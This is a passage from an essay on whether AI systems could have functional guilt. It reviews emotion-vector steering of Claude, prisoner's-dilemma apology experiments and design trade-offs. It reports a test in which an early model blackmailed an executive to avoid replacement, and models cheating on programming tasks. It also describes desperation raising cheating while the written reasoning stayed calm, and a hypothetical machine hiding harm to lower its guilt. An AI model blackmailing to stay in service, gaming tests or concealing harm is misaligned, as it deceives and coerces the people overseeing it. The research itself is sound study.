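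To test whether the vectors affect behaviour, the researchers added them to the model's activity, a method called steering. In one experiment, Claude repeatedly chose between pairs of activities. Steering with "blissful" while Claude read about an activity raised that activity's score by an average of 212 points on the Elo scale, used to rank chess players. On the usual version of that scale, this would raise the chance of Claude choosing an activity over an equally rated rival from 50 to about 77 per cent. Steering with "hostile" lowered scores by 303 points.

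In another experiment, Claude played an email assistant at a fictional company and learned that it was about to be replaced and that the executive responsible was having an affair. An early version of Sonnet 4.5 resorted to blackmail 22 per cent of the time. Steering with "desperate" raised this rate and steering with "calm" lowered it. Moderate anger and reduced nervousness also increased blackmail, but strong anger led Claude to tell the whole company about the affair, which destroyed its leverage. In programming tasks that Claude could not complete honestly, desperation increased cheating and calm reduced it.

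Anthropic's summary does not list guilt among the emotions that changed misconduct. The results make it plausible that a guilty vector could affect behaviour, but they do not show in which direction. Researchers could test this by letting Claude cheat on a programming task, steering it with the guilty vector, and recording whether it admitted cheating and corrected the code. Steering other runs with the vector for shame would help show whether any effect was specific to guilt. To study anticipated guilt, researchers would have to steer Claude before it had a chance to cheat.

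### Emotions, words or situations

Two kinds of criticism concern what the vectors represent. *World Properties without World Models* (2026) examines whether the method detects emotion concepts or just related words. Anthropic had told Claude not to name the emotion in each story, but a story about guilt can avoid the word and still mention a broken promise, a confession and a sleepless night.

The study used static word vectors, which represent each word by the words that usually appear near it, regardless of the sentence it is in. Averaging these vectors was also enough to identify the emotion in newly written stories, even when the stories covered new topics and did not name the emotion. Vectors for the emotion words alone reproduced most of this result. Identifying guilt in a story is therefore weak evidence that a model has a concept of guilt. This criticism does not apply to the steering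 results, which show that changing the vectors inside Claude changes what it does.

In *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?*, Peiris (2026) offers another explanation of the steering results. Claude may represent the kind of situation it is in, such as having few options left or being watched. Because people use emotional language to describe these situations, a vector for desperation would partly overlap with the representation of having few options left. Steering with that vector could then increase cheating even if the model had no state that worked like desperation.

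Peiris draws on Anthropic's report on a later model, Claude Mythos Preview. In one set of tests, vectors for unpleasant emotions made the model stop and think, which reduced destructive actions. But in another, activation of the vector for desperation, also an unpleasant emotion, rose before the model cheated. Peiris argues that the situation explains both results more simply. This argument is not decisive, because unpleasant emotions can have different effects in people too. Guilt and shame are both unpleasant, but in the jail study only guilt-proneness directly predicted less reoffending. An account based on situations can also fit many different results unless it specifies in advance which situations lead to which behaviour.

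Peiris therefore proposes checking how strongly the emotion vectors responded in episodes where the model hid its misconduct. Anthropic had studied these episodes using patterns that an automated method found without starting from a list of emotions. If the patterns for concealment were strong but the emotion vectors barely responded, monitoring emotions would miss some of the most worrying behaviour.

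This matters particularly for guilt, because characters who have done wrong and risk discovery often confess, but they also destroy evidence. If the guilty vector represents that situation, steering with it could encourage either response. In the process model, the vector would then be closer to an appraisal than to a feeling. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) is similarly cautious and concludes that the evidence so far concerns emotion concepts, not complete artificial emotions.

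### Apologies followed by defection

Another way to look for functional guilt is to see what language models do after they have harmed someone. *From Apology to Action* (Ufeoshi, Di Stefano and colleagues, 2026) used the prisoner's dilemma to study Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Mistral Large 3. Each model played only against a copy of itself, and the study produced 8,640 game records.

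The models' scores were penalties, so lower was better. In the standard version, each player got 2 if both cooperated and 6 if both defected. If only one defected, it got 0 and its partner got 10. The experimenters told the models what had supposedly happened in the previous round. Each copy then decided whether to apologise and chose a reason from a list that included remorse, repairing trust and future benefit. After seeing each other's decisions, both copies chose whether to cooperate.

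GPT-5.5 and Gemini apologised almost every time they had supposedly defected, and rarely otherwise. Claude was less consistent, and sometimes apologised even after both players had cooperated. Mistral almost always apologised when it had cooperated and its partner had exploited it, so its apologies are poor evidence that it classed its own action as wrong.

In most games, the experimenters also described an earlier round and who had apologised after it. When Claude had just defected against a cooperative partner, it apologised about 70 per cent of the time if both players had apologised after the earlier round, but only 23 per cent if Claude alone had. This resembles the social guilt in the simulations, which depends on whether the partner shows guilt too. But Claude may just have been imitating the polite exchange described to it.

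Behaviour after an apology varied greatly. After exploiting its partner, Claude cooperated in the next round 73 per cent of the time if it had apologised and 41 per cent if it had not. GPT-5.5 and Gemini nearly always cooperated after apologising for exploiting a partner. But after both players had defected, Mistral cooperated 49 per cent of the time with an apology and 94 per cent without one. In the games without a description of an earlier round, both players defected after all 30 of Mistral's apologies for being exploited.

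The models' stated reasons did little to predict whether both players then cooperated. When a model had exploited its partner and said it wanted to repair trust, both players then cooperated about 74 per cent of the time with Claude, but only 23 per cent with Mistral. The models chose their reasons after deciding whether to apologise, so the reasons may not describe what led to that decision.

In a second experiment, a model that apologised could take over some of its partner's penalty. The table shows what happened after a model exploited a cooperative partner. Each model played 30 such games, and the last three columns cover only those in which it offered compensation.

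| Model | Games with compensation | Average points taken over | Apologiser then cooperated | Both then cooperated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 14 | 3.7 | 36% | 21% |
| GPT-5.5 | 29 | 4.4 | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8 | 5.0 | 100% | 100% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 30 | 3.5 | 60% | 3% |

When Claude apologised without offering compensation, both players cooperated in 9 of 16 games (56 per cent), compared with 21 per cent when it offered compensation. Compensation was therefore not a reliable sign of better conduct. But the numbers are small and Claude chose when to offer it, so they do not show that offering it made cooperation less likely.

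Gemini took over an average of 5.0 points of the victim's penalty, which fits equity theory better than the idea that guilty agents want to repair the harm fully. After one player exploits the other, taking over 5 points leaves both with a penalty of 5. The exploiter would have to take over 8 to give the victim the result of mutual cooperation in the standard game. In one game, Gemini's stated reason was to share the penalty equally. But it took over points in only eight games, and 5 may just be an easy number to choose.

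Some apologies that preceded defection may have resulted from confusion. The experimenters called defection "Option A" and cooperation "Option B". Claude sometimes apologised, suggested that both players cooperate by choosing Option A, and then chose it. In one game it even took on two points of its partner's penalty before both defected. A dishonest player would have had more reason to recommend Option B and then choose A. Mistral also recommended Option A after its partner had exploited it. It chose A in all 30 games of the second experiment, while its partner cooperated in 21 of them.

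The study does not show whether any of the models has functional guilt, because nobody measured or altered a guilt-like state inside them. The models had not made the earlier choices for which they apologised, and the compensation did not count towards a final score. The experiments do show that apology, payment and better conduct do not always occur together, so someone who wants all three from a machine cannot assume that training it to apologise will produce the other two.

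### Choices that the human evidence leaves open

A designer first has to decide whether guilt should work as a penalty that the machine tries to reduce or as concern for the person it harmed. The relief account describes the first design, which is risky because the machine may have easier ways to reduce the penalty than repairing the harm.

Suppose a machine causes 10 units of harm and has 10 points of guilt. Repairing the harm takes 6 units of effort and removes all the guilt. An apology takes 1 unit and removes 6 points. Hiding the harm takes 2 units and removes all the guilt, because guilt depends on reported harm. One machine minimises effort plus guilt, while another minimises effort plus the remaining harm.

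| Response | Effort plus remaining guilt | Effort plus remaining harm |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 10 | 10 |
| Apologise | 5 | 11 |
| Hide the harm | 2 | 12 |
| Repair the harm | 6 | 6 |

The first machine hides the harm or, if it can't, apologises without repairing it, while the second machine repairs it. The numbers are invented, and the conclusion is an inference, not an experimental result. But the conclusion follows for any machine that seeks relief and can get it more easily without repairing the harm.

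Arkin's adaptor would have a similar weakness if it could learn to keep its guilt low. Its guilt depends on damage exceeding the forecast, so it could avoid guilt by overstating the forecast. This would be of limited use, because the governor would then forbid some of the attacks. In Claude's programming tasks, activity along the desperate vector fell once a shortcut passed the tests, even though Claude had not solved the real problem. The fall may only reflect the change in the situation, as Peiris suggests, but it shows how a bad solution can end a guilt-like state if the condition for ending it is too easy to meet.

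Even a machine designed to act on concern for the victim may do better by underestimating the harm than by repairing it, if it has to estimate the harm itself. The estimate therefore has to come from something the machine cannot influence, such as an independent inspection.

The designer also has to decide what ends the guilt. A machine may wait if its guilt ends with time alone, or press the victim to forgive if forgiveness ends it. It has less reason to do either if its guilt ends when the victim has recovered. Under that rule, it should not matter who repairs the damage. The three-year-olds who had harmed someone, however, stayed tense when somebody else put things right. Giving a machine the same reaction would be a mistake if it led the machine to interfere with a repair a person was already making.

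It is harder to decide who should benefit from the repair and who should bear the loss. Suppose a machine counts each unit of harm to other people as 1, but counts harm that it caused itself as 1.5. By its count, taking one unit from a bystander and giving it to the victim reduces the total harm by 0.5. The machine would then behave like the participants who compensated their victims at other people's expense. It would stop if it also counted the bystander's loss as harm that it had caused, because both losses would then count as 1.5. This matters in practice for a chatbot that handles complaints, because any refund it offers is somebody else's money.

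The designer also has to decide how much one guilt-like episode should change a robot's later behaviour. The evidence about lasting change in people is too thin to suggest a rule. An armed robot that never fires again after one mistake may be safe, but a medical robot that stops treating patients may not be. A narrow lesson, such as never using a certain bomb near a certain building, could leave the robot just as dangerous elsewhere.

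An ordinary conversation does not change a language model's weights, so an apology in one conversation need not affect how the model behaves in the next. For that, the model needs a record of what it did, or further training. Training on many examples of apology could teach it to apologise without making it more careful. Developers would also have to reward it for acting carefully when it later has a similar opportunity to cause harm.

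### Whether functional guilt has to be unpleasant

Arkin and colleagues say that their robot has no inner sense of guilt, only a variable that can modify its behaviour. Sofroniew and colleagues say that functional emotions do not imply that a model feels anything. On this view, a machine can have functional guilt without feeling anything unpleasant.

A borrower might own up because discomfort makes staying silent seem £60 worse. A machine could make the same choice without feeling anything by subtracting 60 from the value it assigns to silence. A number can therefore replace discomfort in the decision if discomfort contributes nothing else to it.

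Pereira, Han and colleagues, in *Guilt for Non-Humans*, also think guilt can be useful in agents without human-like bodies. Yet they describe human guilt as working through "internal suffering", which deters people from doing wrong and presses them to confess and apologise afterwards. Their evolutionary model would represent this suffering as a larger loss of payoff when an agent apologises. If the model captures everything that matters, suffering is just the form that loss takes in people. But if suffering also directs people's attention or keeps the wrong in their minds, the model leaves out part of what guilt does.

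Guilt may also have to be unpleasant to convince other people. A victim may want the person who harmed her to feel bad about it, and may not be satisfied with an apology from something that can't. However, Ufeoshi and colleagues cite research by Ohtsubo and Watanabe in which people judged apologies to be more sincere when those apologising gave up more to make them. This suggests that a visible sacrifice can also help convince people, though a machine may have little of its own to give up.

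Balkenius and Canamero argue that if robots can learn to value outcomes, understand responsibility and predict the effects of their actions, they will have the foundation for feeling guilt. Many philosophers hold that to have a mental state is to have something that plays the right causal role. If they are right, a sufficiently faithful copy of guilt would be guilt, and it might be painful. Others think that feeling depends on a living body or on some other property that computers lack, in which case even a perfect copy of the behaviour might involve no suffering.

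This disagreement creates a moral risk for anyone who tries to make artificial guilt more realistic. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger has called for a moratorium on research that risks creating conscious machines, partly because such machines might suffer. The concern applies especially clearly to guilt, which is often supposed to work by being unpleasant. A guilt value that never falls, like the one in Arkin's adaptor, would be especially bad if the machine could feel it. A company may also run thousands of copies of the same model, and each might suffer.

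If a moral classifier or a plain penalty prevents harm equally well, there is little reason to take this risk. A designer who still wants guilt to lead to repair could make it mild and end it as soon as the victim has recovered. Training a model not to express guilt would be a poor safeguard. Anthropic warns that suppressing emotional expression may leave the underlying representations in place and teach the model to conceal them. In its experiments, desperation sometimes increased cheating while the model's written reasoning remained calm.
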